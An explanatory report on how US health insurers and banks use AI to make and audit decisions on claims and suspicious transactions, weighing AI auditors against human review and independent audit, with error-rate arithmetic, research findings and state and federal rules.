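# AI Systems That Audit Other AI Systems in Health Claims and Financial Compliance, and Who Audits the Auditor

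## How health claims and bank transactions are decided and checked

Health insurers and banks in the United States judge huge numbers of individual cases. An insurer decides whether to pay for a scan or an operation, and a bank decides whether a payment looks like money laundering. Software has done part of this work for decades, and AI now does some of it. More recently, companies and researchers have proposed using AI to check the decisions as well. In this report, a *decision system* is the software that approves, denies, flags or routes a case, and an *AI auditor* is an AI system that examines those decisions and reports errors. An AI auditor's work would depend on how the decisions are made, and that process is quite different for a hospital bill than for a cash deposit.

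### A health claim, from request to appeal

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The insurer or public programme that covers the patient is the *payer*, and the doctor or hospital that will send the bill is the *provider*. For many expensive services, the payer will pay only if it approved the care in advance. This requirement is called *prior authorization*, and payers defend it as a way to avoid spending on care of little value. The provider's office sends the diagnosis, a procedure code and the clinical notes, and the payer compares them with its written criteria for when a knee needs a scan.

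At this step payers use AI mostly to sort requests. Software converts incoming documents, some of them faxed, into text, extracts the clinical facts and compares them with the criteria. The system of one vendor, Cohere, also uses past requests that clinicians reviewed to estimate the probability that the care is medically necessary, and approves the request if that probability exceeds a set threshold. An insurer described this system in its answer to a survey by state insurance regulators, which their national association, NAIC, published in May 2025. Another insurer wrote that its model was used to approve a request automatically or send it to a person for normal review, "and NOT to deny authorizations".

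Executives say the same in public. WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026) quotes David Cordani, the chief executive of the insurer Cigna, telling members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Stacie Sutter, who works for Ensemble Health Partners, a company that handles billing for providers, accepts that such statements are technically true but thinks they omit the important part. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, she argues that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter's employer has a stake in the dispute, but her account of the process matches what the insurers told the regulators. If software approves the easy requests and people see only the rest, then a denial begins when the software does not approve a request. This is so even where a person must make the final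 decision, as laws in Iowa and elsewhere now require for denials on medical grounds, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Sutter also says that doctors do not review a random sample of requests, so a request that the software wrongly approves may go through without anyone reading it.

If the payer approves the scan, the patient has it, and the provider translates the visit into billing codes and sends a claim. Providers use AI scribes to listen to the consultation, draft the clinical note and help capture the billing codes. They use other AI tools to draft prior authorization requests and handle appeals. TechTarget reports that the use of scribes "has exploded in the last year". *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), describes a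 busy market in which most vendors sell either to insurers or to providers, and a few newer ones sell to both.

The payer then reviews the claim itself. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, by the health policy research nonprofit KFF, treats this as a distinct step from prior authorization, and approval at the earlier step does not guarantee payment. The payer's system checks that the patient had cover on the day, that nobody has already billed for the same scan, and that the codes fit each other and the contract. Insurers selling plans through HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own cover, received about 496 million claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which draws on data the insurers must give the federal government. They denied 19% of the claims from providers inside their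 networks, or about 85 million. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons that insurers gave, while administrative faults such as duplicates and missing information made up 25%. Another 36% were recorded as "other", which gives anyone auditing the denials from the public data no usable explanation.

A patient or provider who disagrees with a denial can appeal, first to the payer and then, for certain kinds of denial, to an independent reviewer. Patients in HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, and insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of those appeals. Appeals were more common and succeeded more often for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. Insurers there made 52.8 million determinations in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part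 (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Figures for 2025 cover more of the market. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the percentages that 14 large insurers had to post on their websites:

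| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Does an upheld denial go automatically to an independent reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% | No |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% | No |

The 2024 and 2025 figures for Medicare Advantage were calculated differently, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% does not show a trend. The 2024 figure covers appeals across the programme, while the 2025 figure is an average for the six largest insurers, weighted by enrolment. The last column may matter more, since the inspector general of the US health department has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully because an independent reviewer will see any they uphold.

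The regulators' survey is the most complete count of how many insurers use AI. Sixteen states required answers from 93 insurers, most of them large, between October 2024 and January 2025, and 84% said they used it. That figure is broad, because it covers use "in some capacity" (NAIC, 2025), and Humphreys (2025) notes in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the definition included ordinary statistical models. Of the 76 insurers that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of them had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests with a view to denial, and four of them had it in production. The regulators keep each company's answers confidential, so outsiders cannot identify those four or compare the answers with executives' public assurances.

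Those answers are also nearly two years old, and most of the information released since then comes from insurers. Tim Noel, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, told investors in April 2026 that nearly 95% of requests now arrive electronically and that the company processes about half of those in real time (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The industry's trade groups surveyed their own members and reported 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations since insurers pledged to reduce them, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026).

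Appeals are the check patients know about, but payers also run their own. Supervisors re-read samples of decisions, internal auditors look at whole departments, and some companies use *model validation*, in which people who did not build a model test whether it works for its intended use. State insurance departments can also examine companies. Humphreys reports that 64 of the 84 companies in the survey documented the validation of their models and 59 audited the models.

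Health Care Uncovered's *New Report* describes patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group for software that would write a prior authorization request, decide it, appeal the denial and review the appeal. The whole exchange could then happen without people. The group behind the report campaigns against insurers' practices, and it concedes that a patent does not show that anyone has used the software.

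### A bank transaction, from deposit to report

The owner of a small restaurant might deposit $9,000 in cash each day from Monday to Wednesday. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 by one person in a day. Her deposits, each just under that threshold, may be an attempt to avoid the report, which is an offence known as structuring, or they may be the takings from three busy nights.

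The bank's monitoring system checks the activity on each account against a set of rules, such as one that flags several cash deposits just below the reporting threshold within a week. Many systems also use statistical or machine-learning models to score how unusual the activity is for that kind of customer. When the activity matches a rule, or the score is high enough, the system raises an *alert*. An analyst reviews the account's history and the customer's line of business, and closes the alert with a note if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise the case goes to an investigator, who traces the money through linked accounts and writes up the findings. AI can be used at any of these stages, to score transactions, rank alerts so that analysts see the most suspicious first, or draft the investigator's report.

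Finally, the bank decides whether to file a *suspicious activity report* with the Treasury. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, a bank must file when transactions add up to $5,000 or more and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve money laundering or another crime, were designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation that the bank can find. The restaurant owner's $27,000 is well over the threshold, so the decision depends on whether the bank can find a reasonable explanation for it.

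Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of the 2025 reports. FinCEN's annual figures leave out the alerts that analysts closed without filing a report. They also do not cover banks' use of AI, so they cannot be compared with the insurance regulators' survey.

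Quality staff at banks re-read a sample of closed alerts. Other staff look at transactions that fell just short of a rule's threshold, to see whether the rule is missing things it should catch. Banks also validate their models, with federal guidance on how to do so, and the law requires internal auditors or an outside party to test the whole anti-money-laundering programme independently. Government examiners then review all of it. Unlike in health care, the person affected has little chance to appeal, because the law forbids the bank to tell the restaurant owner about a report on her.

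The results reported back also don't establish whether the bank was right. IRS criminal investigators told FinCEN that 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing from a financial institution, and that suspicious activity reports prompted most of those. The reports are therefore useful, but this figure is a percentage of investigations, so it cannot show what share of 4.8 million reports described a crime.

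### Two kinds of error

A decision system can wrongly stop something legitimate, as when a payer denies a scan that the patient needs or a bank flags a business's legitimate income. It can also let through a bill for a scan that nobody performed, or a launderer's deposits.

Patients bear most of the harm from a wrong denial. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state legislators, cited a KFF survey of people whose insurers had denied their claims. Of these, 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the care their doctor recommended, 24% said their health declined, and 55% paid more than they had expected. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so the survey measures the effects of denials but not how many were wrong. Becker's ASC's *The unraveling of prior authorization* summarises an American Medical Association survey in which 82% of physicians, who have a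 stake in the dispute, said that prior authorization at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment. Providers also lose staff time or go unpaid when a claim is wrongly denied.

When a payer wrongly pays a claim, it bears the loss first and then passes it on through premiums and taxes. The patient may also have undergone a procedure that did them no good. When a bank wrongly flags a transaction, the customer may have a payment frozen or an account closed without explanation, and the bank pays for the hours its investigators spend. Wrongly passing a transaction harms the victims of the crime. The bank may lose nothing unless a regulator finds out, but the penalties can then be large. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three institutions, including TD Bank.

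Changing the approval threshold reduces one of the two errors and increases the other. If a payer raises the probability required for its system to approve a request, the system approves fewer unnecessary scans but sends more necessary ones into the group that can be denied. An auditor that checks for only one kind of error will therefore credit the payer with an improvement when it has only traded one error for the other.

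Wrong denials are also easier to notice than wrong payments, because a wrongly denied patient has a reason to complain, whereas nobody complains about being wrongly paid. But appeals are a poor guide to how many denials are wrong. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, about 470,000 of 4.1 million denials (11.5%) were appealed, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of those. The number of wrong denials is 380,000 if every unchallenged denial was correct, but nearer 3.3 million if the unchallenged denials were as weak as the challenged ones. Appeal figures cannot narrow that range, and even the lower figure may be too high because, as KFF notes, a reversal sometimes means only that the provider left out a document the first time.

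### Three things called "audit"

Debates about auditing these systems are confusing partly because people use "audit" for three different jobs. The most familiar is checking single decisions. The auditor reviews the file on the knee scan and decides whether the payer should have approved the scan. If so, the patient gets it. This kind of check happens in an appeal, or when a supervisor reopens a closed alert.

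To measure a system's error rate, an auditor needs a random sample of its decisions, including approvals and decisions nobody disputed, and has to work out the right answer for each. If reviewers find 20 wrong decisions in a random sample of 1,000, the system's error rate is about 2%, give or take a percentage point, provided the reviewers are right. The federal government has long estimated wrong payments in traditional Medicare this way. A thousand appeals would be far less useful for estimating the error rate than a thousand random files, because people choose which denials to appeal.

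Another kind of check covers an organisation's procedures, such as whether it validated its model before using it, who has the authority to overrule the model, and whether it keeps records that an examiner could follow. The insurers' answers about validation and testing are evidence of this kind. They establish that most of the companies have a process, but not how often the models err. Excellent paperwork doesn't mean that a system is good, and a company can fail an examination because it didn't document a system that works well.

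### The regress

Each of these checks can also fail. Suppose an insurer installs an AI auditor that reads every decision its system makes. The auditor will pass some wrong decisions as correct. Each of those is a *miss*, and the insurer cannot find misses by reading the auditor's reports, because the reports leave them out. So the insurer needs a check on the auditor, such as another AI system, a doctor or an outside firm, and that check will have misses too. Every auditor therefore seems to need an auditor, a problem called the *regress*. The problem is older than AI, since supervisors and accounting firms also make mistakes.

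There are three main views about who should check decisions on health claims and bank transactions. One is that AI auditors should do it. Another is that people should do it and remain responsible for the decisions. The third is that it should be done by outside auditors whom the audited company does not choose.

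## The case for AI auditors: more decisions than people can review

People who want AI to check other AI usually start by pointing out that decision systems produce more decisions than anyone has time to read, so human checkers read a few and leave the rest. In *AI auditing AI*, Alan Shark, who teaches at George Mason University's school of policy and government, argues that people "cannot realistically keep up". He adds that an AI auditor does not get tired, can run tests that nobody could do by hand, and can report a problem while it is still happening.

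Companies that sell auditing tools make the same argument more bluntly. *The Cinderella Effect* (2025), by the consultancy Ankura, describes quality control at a typical bank, where a junior analyst re-reads 2% of cases, confirms faults that everyone already knew about, and writes a report that nobody reads promptly. A few years ago, Ankura introduced a tool for drawing better samples, and it now promotes AI agents that build on that tool. MDaudit (2026), which sells auditing software to hospitals, promises that its new AI product will let audit teams examine more claims "instead of sampling a small fraction of claims reactively".

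### How many reviewers it would take

When supporters of AI auditors say that people cannot review every decision, they partly mean that nobody will pay for it. Suppose an insurer decides one million claims a year, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. The checking would take about 167,000 hours, or the work of about 100 people at 1,600 hours a year. A large insurer could hire that many, but if each cost $100,000 a year with overheads, the checking would add about $10 to the cost of every claim.

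At real volumes, the answer depends on which decisions people would re-read. The table applies the same ten minutes to the earlier figures for health claims and suspicious activity reports, and to the 900 million transactions a month that Finshape (2025), a software vendor, says HSBC processes.

| Decisions to re-read | Number in a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorizations denied | 4.1 million | 430 |
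| Suspicious activity reports from US financial institutions | 4.8 million | 500 |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization decisions | 52.8 million | 5,500 |
| Claims received by HealthCare.gov insurers | 496 million | 52,000 |
| Transactions at HSBC | 10.8 billion | 1.1 million |

The argument that there are too many decisions for people to review is weak for denials. About 430 people could re-read every request that insurers denied across the whole Medicare Advantage programme in 2024. The argument is much stronger for approvals, paid claims and transactions that never raised an alert, which are also the decisions nobody complains about. Reviewing every transaction at HSBC by hand would be close to impossible, since even at ten seconds per transaction the bank would need almost 19,000 people who did nothing else.

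Ten minutes is an assumption made for convenience. A simple claim might take one minute to review and a long hospital stay several hours. The consulting firm KPMG estimates that preparing for one financial crime investigation took 45 minutes before AI tools shortened it. At an hour each, the suspicious activity reports would need 3,000 reviewers. Volumes are also growing. Medicare Advantage insurers made about 3 million more prior authorization decisions in 2024 than in 2023, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing the additional decisions alone would occupy about 300 people.

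### What a sample leaves uncorrected

Supporters also object that a sample measures errors without fixing most of them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, reviews a random sample of traditional Medicare claims every year, as CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* explains. AAPC reports that CMS has cut the sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500. For fiscal 2025, the agency estimated that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper (CMS, 2026), but that estimate can't show which of the unsampled claims were paid improperly.

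An AI auditor that read every claim could find some improper payments. It could not resolve all of them, because CMS also counts a payment as improper when the file holds too little information to judge it. In those cases, the AI auditor would have to ask the provider for more documents, as a person would.

A worked example shows how much more an AI auditor might find. Suppose that 20,000 of an insurer's one million decisions are wrong, and that people who re-read a file always reach the right answer. An AI auditor that judges 95% of decisions correctly would flag 19,000 of the wrong ones. It would also flag 49,000 of the 980,000 correct ones, and people would have to review all 68,000. The table also includes a weaker auditor that is right 80% of the time. One bank set 80% as the minimum accuracy for AI outputs used in taking on customers, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen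 financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, an account of an October 2026 report by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Method | Files people read | Full-time reviewers | Wrong decisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every file | 1,000,000 | 104 | 20,000 |
| People read a random 2% | 20,000 | 2 | 400 |
| People read the objections of a 95% accurate AI auditor | 68,000 | 7 | 19,000 |
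| People read the objections of an 80% accurate AI auditor | 212,000 | 22 | 16,000 |

Even the weaker auditor finds 40 times as many errors as the sample does. But more than nine in ten of its objections are mistaken, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop reading carefully. The example also assumes that the auditor is as accurate on the decision system's mistakes as on its correct decisions. If the two systems tend to fail on the same cases, the auditor will find fewer errors than the table shows.

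The table understates the value of sampling because many errors have a common cause, which a sample can expose. If 50 of the 400 errors in the sample came from one misread procedure code, the insurer could correct the rule and then search its records for every claim with that code. Reading every file has the clearest advantage for isolated errors, such as a request denied because the software overlooked one line in a clinical note, since sampling is much worse at catching them.

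### How an AI auditor works

If the payer denied the knee scan request, the AI auditor would need the request, the patient's medical record, the policy that applied that day, and the decision. With only the request and its codes, it could check whether the codes are consistent with each other, but not whether the patient needed the scan. For this reason, MDaudit's product compares the medical record with the coded claim.

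The auditor also depends on those documents being genuine. Mintz's *From Innovation to Regulation* describes a case in which prosecutors allege that defendants used AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. The alleged scheme led to about $703 million in false claims. An auditor that accepted such a recording would mark the claim as correct.

The auditor next finds the relevant passages in the record and the policy. The designer then has to decide whether to show the auditor the first verdict.

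If the auditor decides afresh, it works from the request, the record and the policy without seeing the first system's verdict, so that verdict can't influence it. Other software then compares the two verdicts. This means the payer does the whole job twice. A disagreement alone also doesn't show which system is wrong, and on borderline requests two competent doctors might disagree as well. If the first system reached the right verdict for a bad reason, the two verdicts match and the bad reason goes unnoticed.

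Alternatively, the auditor can review the first system's reasons, checking that the clinical note cited in the denial exists, that the policy contains the rule, and that the dates are right. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of AI that sorts anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, measured faults of this kind, including wrong amounts, citations of nonexistent policies and facts absent from the evidence. This check can take less work, and it gives a human reviewer something specific to look at. But an explanation can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. Suppose the payer's system denied the scan on the grounds that the patient had not tried physiotherapy, but overlooked a letter from a physiotherapist at another clinic. Everything in its explanation might match the documents it cited. A persuasive explanation might also lead the auditor to the same conclusion.

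Some designs combine the two. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes one for security alerts. Like a bank's alerts, most of these need investigation before anyone knows whether they matter. One agent requests evidence and proposes a verdict with a confidence score. A second agent, the adversary, receives the verdict and evidence and tries to challenge the verdict. A third weighs the verdict against the challenge, and the first agent may have to do another round. The adversary works from the evidence that the first agent requested, so all three can still miss a document that the first agent didn't ask for.

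When the auditor objects, the case has to go to a person. The simplest rule is to send every disagreement to a reviewer, along with both verdicts and the evidence. A payer with too few reviewers can send only the disagreements where the auditor is confident or the stakes are high, though this leaves some errors in place. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* recommends that people handle only the hardest cases, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total. Reviewing 15% of one million cases at ten minutes each would still occupy about 16 people.

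McKinsey also describes "critic" agents that correct small faults, such as badly formatted inputs, and rerun the work without involving anyone. This saves time, but if the system keeps only the final version, nobody will know how often the first attempt failed.

The log therefore has to include more than the outcome. In an interview for *AI governance in AML compliance* (Ifrim, 2026), Osman Saçarçelik of the German bank Commerzbank says supervisors increasingly ask how a bank produced and challenged a result, and why its system raised an alert in one case and not in another. To answer, a bank would need to keep the documents the auditor read, the versions of the model and the policy, both verdicts with their reasons, every repeated attempt, and the human reviewer's decision. It would also need these records for cases where the systems agreed, because those cases include any errors that both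 missed.

A log is needed because running the auditor again later may not reproduce its original decision. The Tribune reports that in the evaluations McKinsey reviewed, consistency across repeated runs ranged from 72% to 100%. At the low end, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. MDaudit's product also learns from each human auditor's decisions, so next year's version may give a different result for the same claim.

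An AI auditor can also check a system before it goes into use. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) proposes a gate in which several AI judges score a new system's outputs against criteria written by investigators. Developers first test whether each candidate judge passes, fails and escalates the same outputs as the investigators did. The gate can stop a bad system from going live without slowing any customer's payment, but it does not correct individual decisions later. People still do the final compliance review in this design.

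### What researchers have measured

The most important number for the worked example is the share of a decision system's errors that an AI auditor finds. The available studies mostly measure related quantities instead.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tested whether AI could pick out the alerts that a bank should escalate, which an auditor would also have to do if it decided each case afresh. The study reports an F1 score, which is high only if the system finds most of the suspicious alerts and escalates few innocent ones. A language model given only the alert scored 0.41, below the 0.56 of a more conventional model that analyses the network of accounts and payments. Retrieving evidence first raised the language model's score to 0.59, and the full method, which added further checks, reached 0.62. A system would score 0.62 if, for example, it caught 62% of the suspicious alerts and 62%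 of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. An auditor at that level would miss many errors and raise many false objections.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) tested AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports. Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts at 70% for completeness, rising to 87% for some types of crime, and estimated the time saved at 61%. A draft that saves time can still omit an important transfer, and a complete draft may describe innocent activity.

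*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the field, found that most evaluations took place offline, away from daily work. One system in the review automates credit card fraud investigations. Its developers tested it on 500 of them, measuring how much evidence it recovered and whether its reasoning was consistent, but not the cost of each decision or how the system coped with people trying to fool it. Another study produced what it called analyst-style reasoning about money laundering but reported no comparison with human analysts.

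In *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles tested AI agents on planning an audit. They write that there are too few specialists to check predictive models as fast as hospitals adopt them, and that a manual safety assessment can take months. Unchecked models can do serious harm in the meantime. The researchers cite an algorithm that used past health costs to estimate medical need and referred too few Black patients for extra care.

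Researchers built two agents to plan a fairness audit of a model that detects colorectal cancer in people under 50. One agent read 39 articles, 17 of which did not cover disparities, and summarised which groups get diagnosed late or die sooner. The other used that summary to recommend patient characteristics to examine and fairness measures to use. A sensible measure would compare how often the model misses cancer in different groups.

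The team ran this with three freely available language models of different sizes. For each, it compared the bare model, an agent without access to the documents, and an agent with access, running each version 100 times. Software scored how close the output was in meaning to a reference statement that experts had reviewed, with 1 as the closest match. Access to the documents improved the first agent's scores with all three models, and with the largest it raised the average from 0.79 to 0.83. For the second agent, access raised the score from 0.61 to 0.69 with the smallest model and made no significant difference with the middle one. The largest did about as well without the documents as with them.

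The researchers acknowledge that similarity to an expert's statement doesn't show that a recommendation is correct. A sentence that named the wrong group could still closely resemble the reference. The 100 runs repeated one task about one disease, so they measure how stable the answers were, not how the agents would do on 100 different audits. The agents examined no patient data and no working model. The study supports using AI to help plan an audit, which could relieve the shortage of experts, but it doesn't estimate how many faults such an audit would find. The models tested are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

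### How much labour AI auditors save

Claims about saved labour are easier to find, and most come from firms that sell the systems or advise on installing them. KPMG reports that AI fills in 50 to 70% of the text of suspicious activity reports in some uses, and removes 80 to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening, where banks check names against lists of sanctioned people and companies. The second figure mostly measures reduced workload rather than accuracy, since a system that closed every alert would remove all the false ones along with every true match. Oliver Wyman's *Reimagining Compliance With Agentic AI* claims that automating up to 70% of manual work can make risk detection as much as four times more accurate. Both numbers are upper limits, so they don't show what a typical bank would get.

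McKinsey's productivity estimates have come down. Its earlier article estimated that one person can supervise 20 or more AI agents and that productivity rises by 200 to 2,000%. By October 2026, productivity in its own projects had roughly doubled, at equal or better quality, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese article on the consultancy's report. That is a gain of about 100%, half the bottom of the earlier range. The evidence came mainly from European banks, and the AI did worse on tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour was plausible. An auditor would face many such questions, because a decision system is least likely to get the easy cases wrong.

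A second McKinsey report that month covered investigations of suspicious transactions. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* relays the report's finding that banks cut human processing time by more than 40%. The report also found that AI-written reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against set checklists, though a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. McKinsey estimated that 30 to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality assurance and on making decisions traceable. If all agents cost the same to run, a bank would spend 43 to 100% as much on checking as on investigating. This is a consultancy's estimate, but it suggests that checking could become one of the larger costs of automation.

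Computing costs also vary with the case. *AMLBench* (2026) tested AI agents on real cryptocurrency thefts and recorded how many tokens (roughly, word fragments) GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, processed for each. The theft from the exchange Bybit took 354 tool calls and 7.13 million tokens, while a smaller case took 43 calls and 90,000 tokens. A routine health claim should need much less computing than the Bybit case, but a payer that wants every file examined has to pay for the long ones too.

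Human oversight may still cost more than computing. For a customer service task in banking, McKinsey put oversight at 70 to 75% of the cost that varies with use, and running the model at 20 to 25%. One way it suggests to save money is to check a sample of outputs instead of all of them, though it warns that a regulated bank should be careful about doing so. Its earlier article also recommended sampling the agents' work. Supporters of AI auditors had complained that people could check only a sample of decisions, but at a bank that followed this advice, people would still check only a sample of the AI's work.

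### Regulators' own AI

Regulators also have too much to review. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money laundering rules. It is also building AI into its supervision and enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*.

The US Department of Justice is working with other agencies on a Health Care Fraud Data Fusion Center, which will use AI to spot new fraud schemes. Mintz, a law firm that represents health companies, expects the center to lead to more investigations. But a search for fraud won't help a patient whose payer wrongly refused to cover a scan.

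CMS has gone further and made AI part of the decision. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states that requires prior authorization for certain outpatient Medicare services. The trial uses AI together with human clinical review to decide requests. The services include knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and CMS chose them partly because of past fraud and waste. WISeR is a decision system as this report uses the term, so it needs an auditor as much as a private insurer's system does. Mintz describes the aims of these federal programmes but gives no error rates.

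The firm also advises health companies to consider auditing themselves with the same AI tools the government uses, which the Department of Justice lists in a public inventory. This is sensible advice for a hospital that wants to avoid prosecution, since it can fix whatever the government would have found. But any error those tools miss would then get past both the hospital's audit and the government's.

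## The case for keeping people in the decision

A person who reads the file can sometimes catch an error that two AI systems have both missed. But supporters of human review mostly point to the harm a wrong decision can do to the patient. If a payer wrongly denies a scan, the patient's illness may get worse before an appeal succeeds, and paying for the scan later doesn't undo that.

They also argue that someone has to answer for a denial. A doctor who signs one could lose their medical licence over it, and can explain the decision to the patient's own doctor. Edward Roche, who writes for providers facing audits, adds in RACmonitor's *Defenses Against AI-Based Medicare Audits* that a human auditor can testify at a hearing about how he reached a decision, but software can't.

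Supporters of human review also see no reason to rely on an AI auditor until it is proven adequate, and the available studies don't show what share of a payer's wrong denials one would find. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make the same argument in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* about companies that develop AI, where AI now writes most of the code. They accept that AI can help with reviewing, but write that it is no substitute for human understanding until someone proves that AI review is adequate. They also write that people don't really approve work if they approve it without understanding it.

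The proposed remedy is an oral examination in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until they can. No company has tried this yet, and the evidence that human review is weakening is indirect. In open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate by mid-2026, which could mean that reviewers pay less attention or that the code needs fewer comments.

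A claims reviewer should find such an examination easier than an engineer would, because she only has to explain why a particular patient doesn't need a knee scan, while the engineer may have to explain a system that nobody fully understands. If she can't explain her decision, there is reason to doubt that she really reviewed the claim.

Banks face the same question with less guidance. Bodkin and colleagues point out that US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised 2026 guidance on banks' models.

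### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Most American rules on this subject require a person to make or review a denial but let software handle approvals. The details depend on who pays for the care. The table draws on KFF's survey of the rules in May 2026 and on *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress by MACPAC, its Medicaid advisory commission.

| Type of cover | Who must decide or review a denial | What remains open |
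|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional must review denials on medical grounds, and the payer may not use an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances | The government never finalised rules on bias that it proposed in 2024 |
| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise | The rule does not mention automation |
| Medicaid paid directly by a state | No equivalent federal rule | MACPAC wants the government to add one |
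| Employers that pay their workers' claims themselves | The plan must give every claim a "full and fair" review | Regulators have not explained what this means for AI |
| Insurance that states regulate | Varies, but in Illinois a "clinical peer" must make denials on medical grounds | Most states have no law on the subject |

Most workers with health coverage from an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. An Illinois worker in one of these plans may therefore get no benefit from the Illinois law.

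More states are passing laws on AI in coverage decisions. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, counted nine states with such laws in April 2026. By July, Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) listed seven enacted that year. The counts seem to overlap because KFF's examples already included Alabama and Utah, so the total is probably below 16. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows AI to take part in decisions but bars it from issuing a denial until a qualified person has reviewed the case with a clinical peer. AI also cannot overrule that peer, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

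Congress could undo much of this. The Trump administration has asked it to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while sparing general consumer protection laws, and KFF considers it unclear whether the insurance laws would be overridden or spared.

Nearly all the state laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. Medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons for denials in HealthCare.gov plans, so most denied claims there would fall outside a typical law. Illinois has begun to close this gap with a second law, in force from 2028. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* explains that the law requires human review whenever a payer *downcodes* a claim, meaning it pays for a cheaper service than the one billed.

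The laws also set few requirements for what a review must involve. The common requirements KFF lists include disclosure of AI use and periodic checks of the AI's accuracy, but no minimum time per file and no test of how often reviewers disagree with the software. Federal rules require states to hire outside organisations to review each Medicaid plan's performance, but MACPAC notes that the federal guidance doesn't require those organisations to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate. A plan could therefore pass every review without any evidence that the doctors named on its denials had read the files.

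### WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI with human review

The largest public test of these ideas is WISeR, the trial of prior authorization in traditional Medicare that began in January 2026. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose one technology company for each state, and the companies use AI to compare requests with Medicare's existing coverage rules.

A provider can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS excludes emergencies, services provided only to hospital inpatients, and cases where delay could put the patient at substantial risk. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that only appropriately licensed clinicians may recommend non-payment. According to Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, a provider can resubmit a refused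 prior authorization request with more evidence or ask to speak to a clinician. If the contractor denies a claim after treatment, the provider can use Medicare's ordinary appeals process.

#### How the contractors earn their money

CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent. Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, reports that the American Heart Association put that share at 10 to 20%. The campaigning newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, puts it at up to 25%. It also reports that CMS's actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

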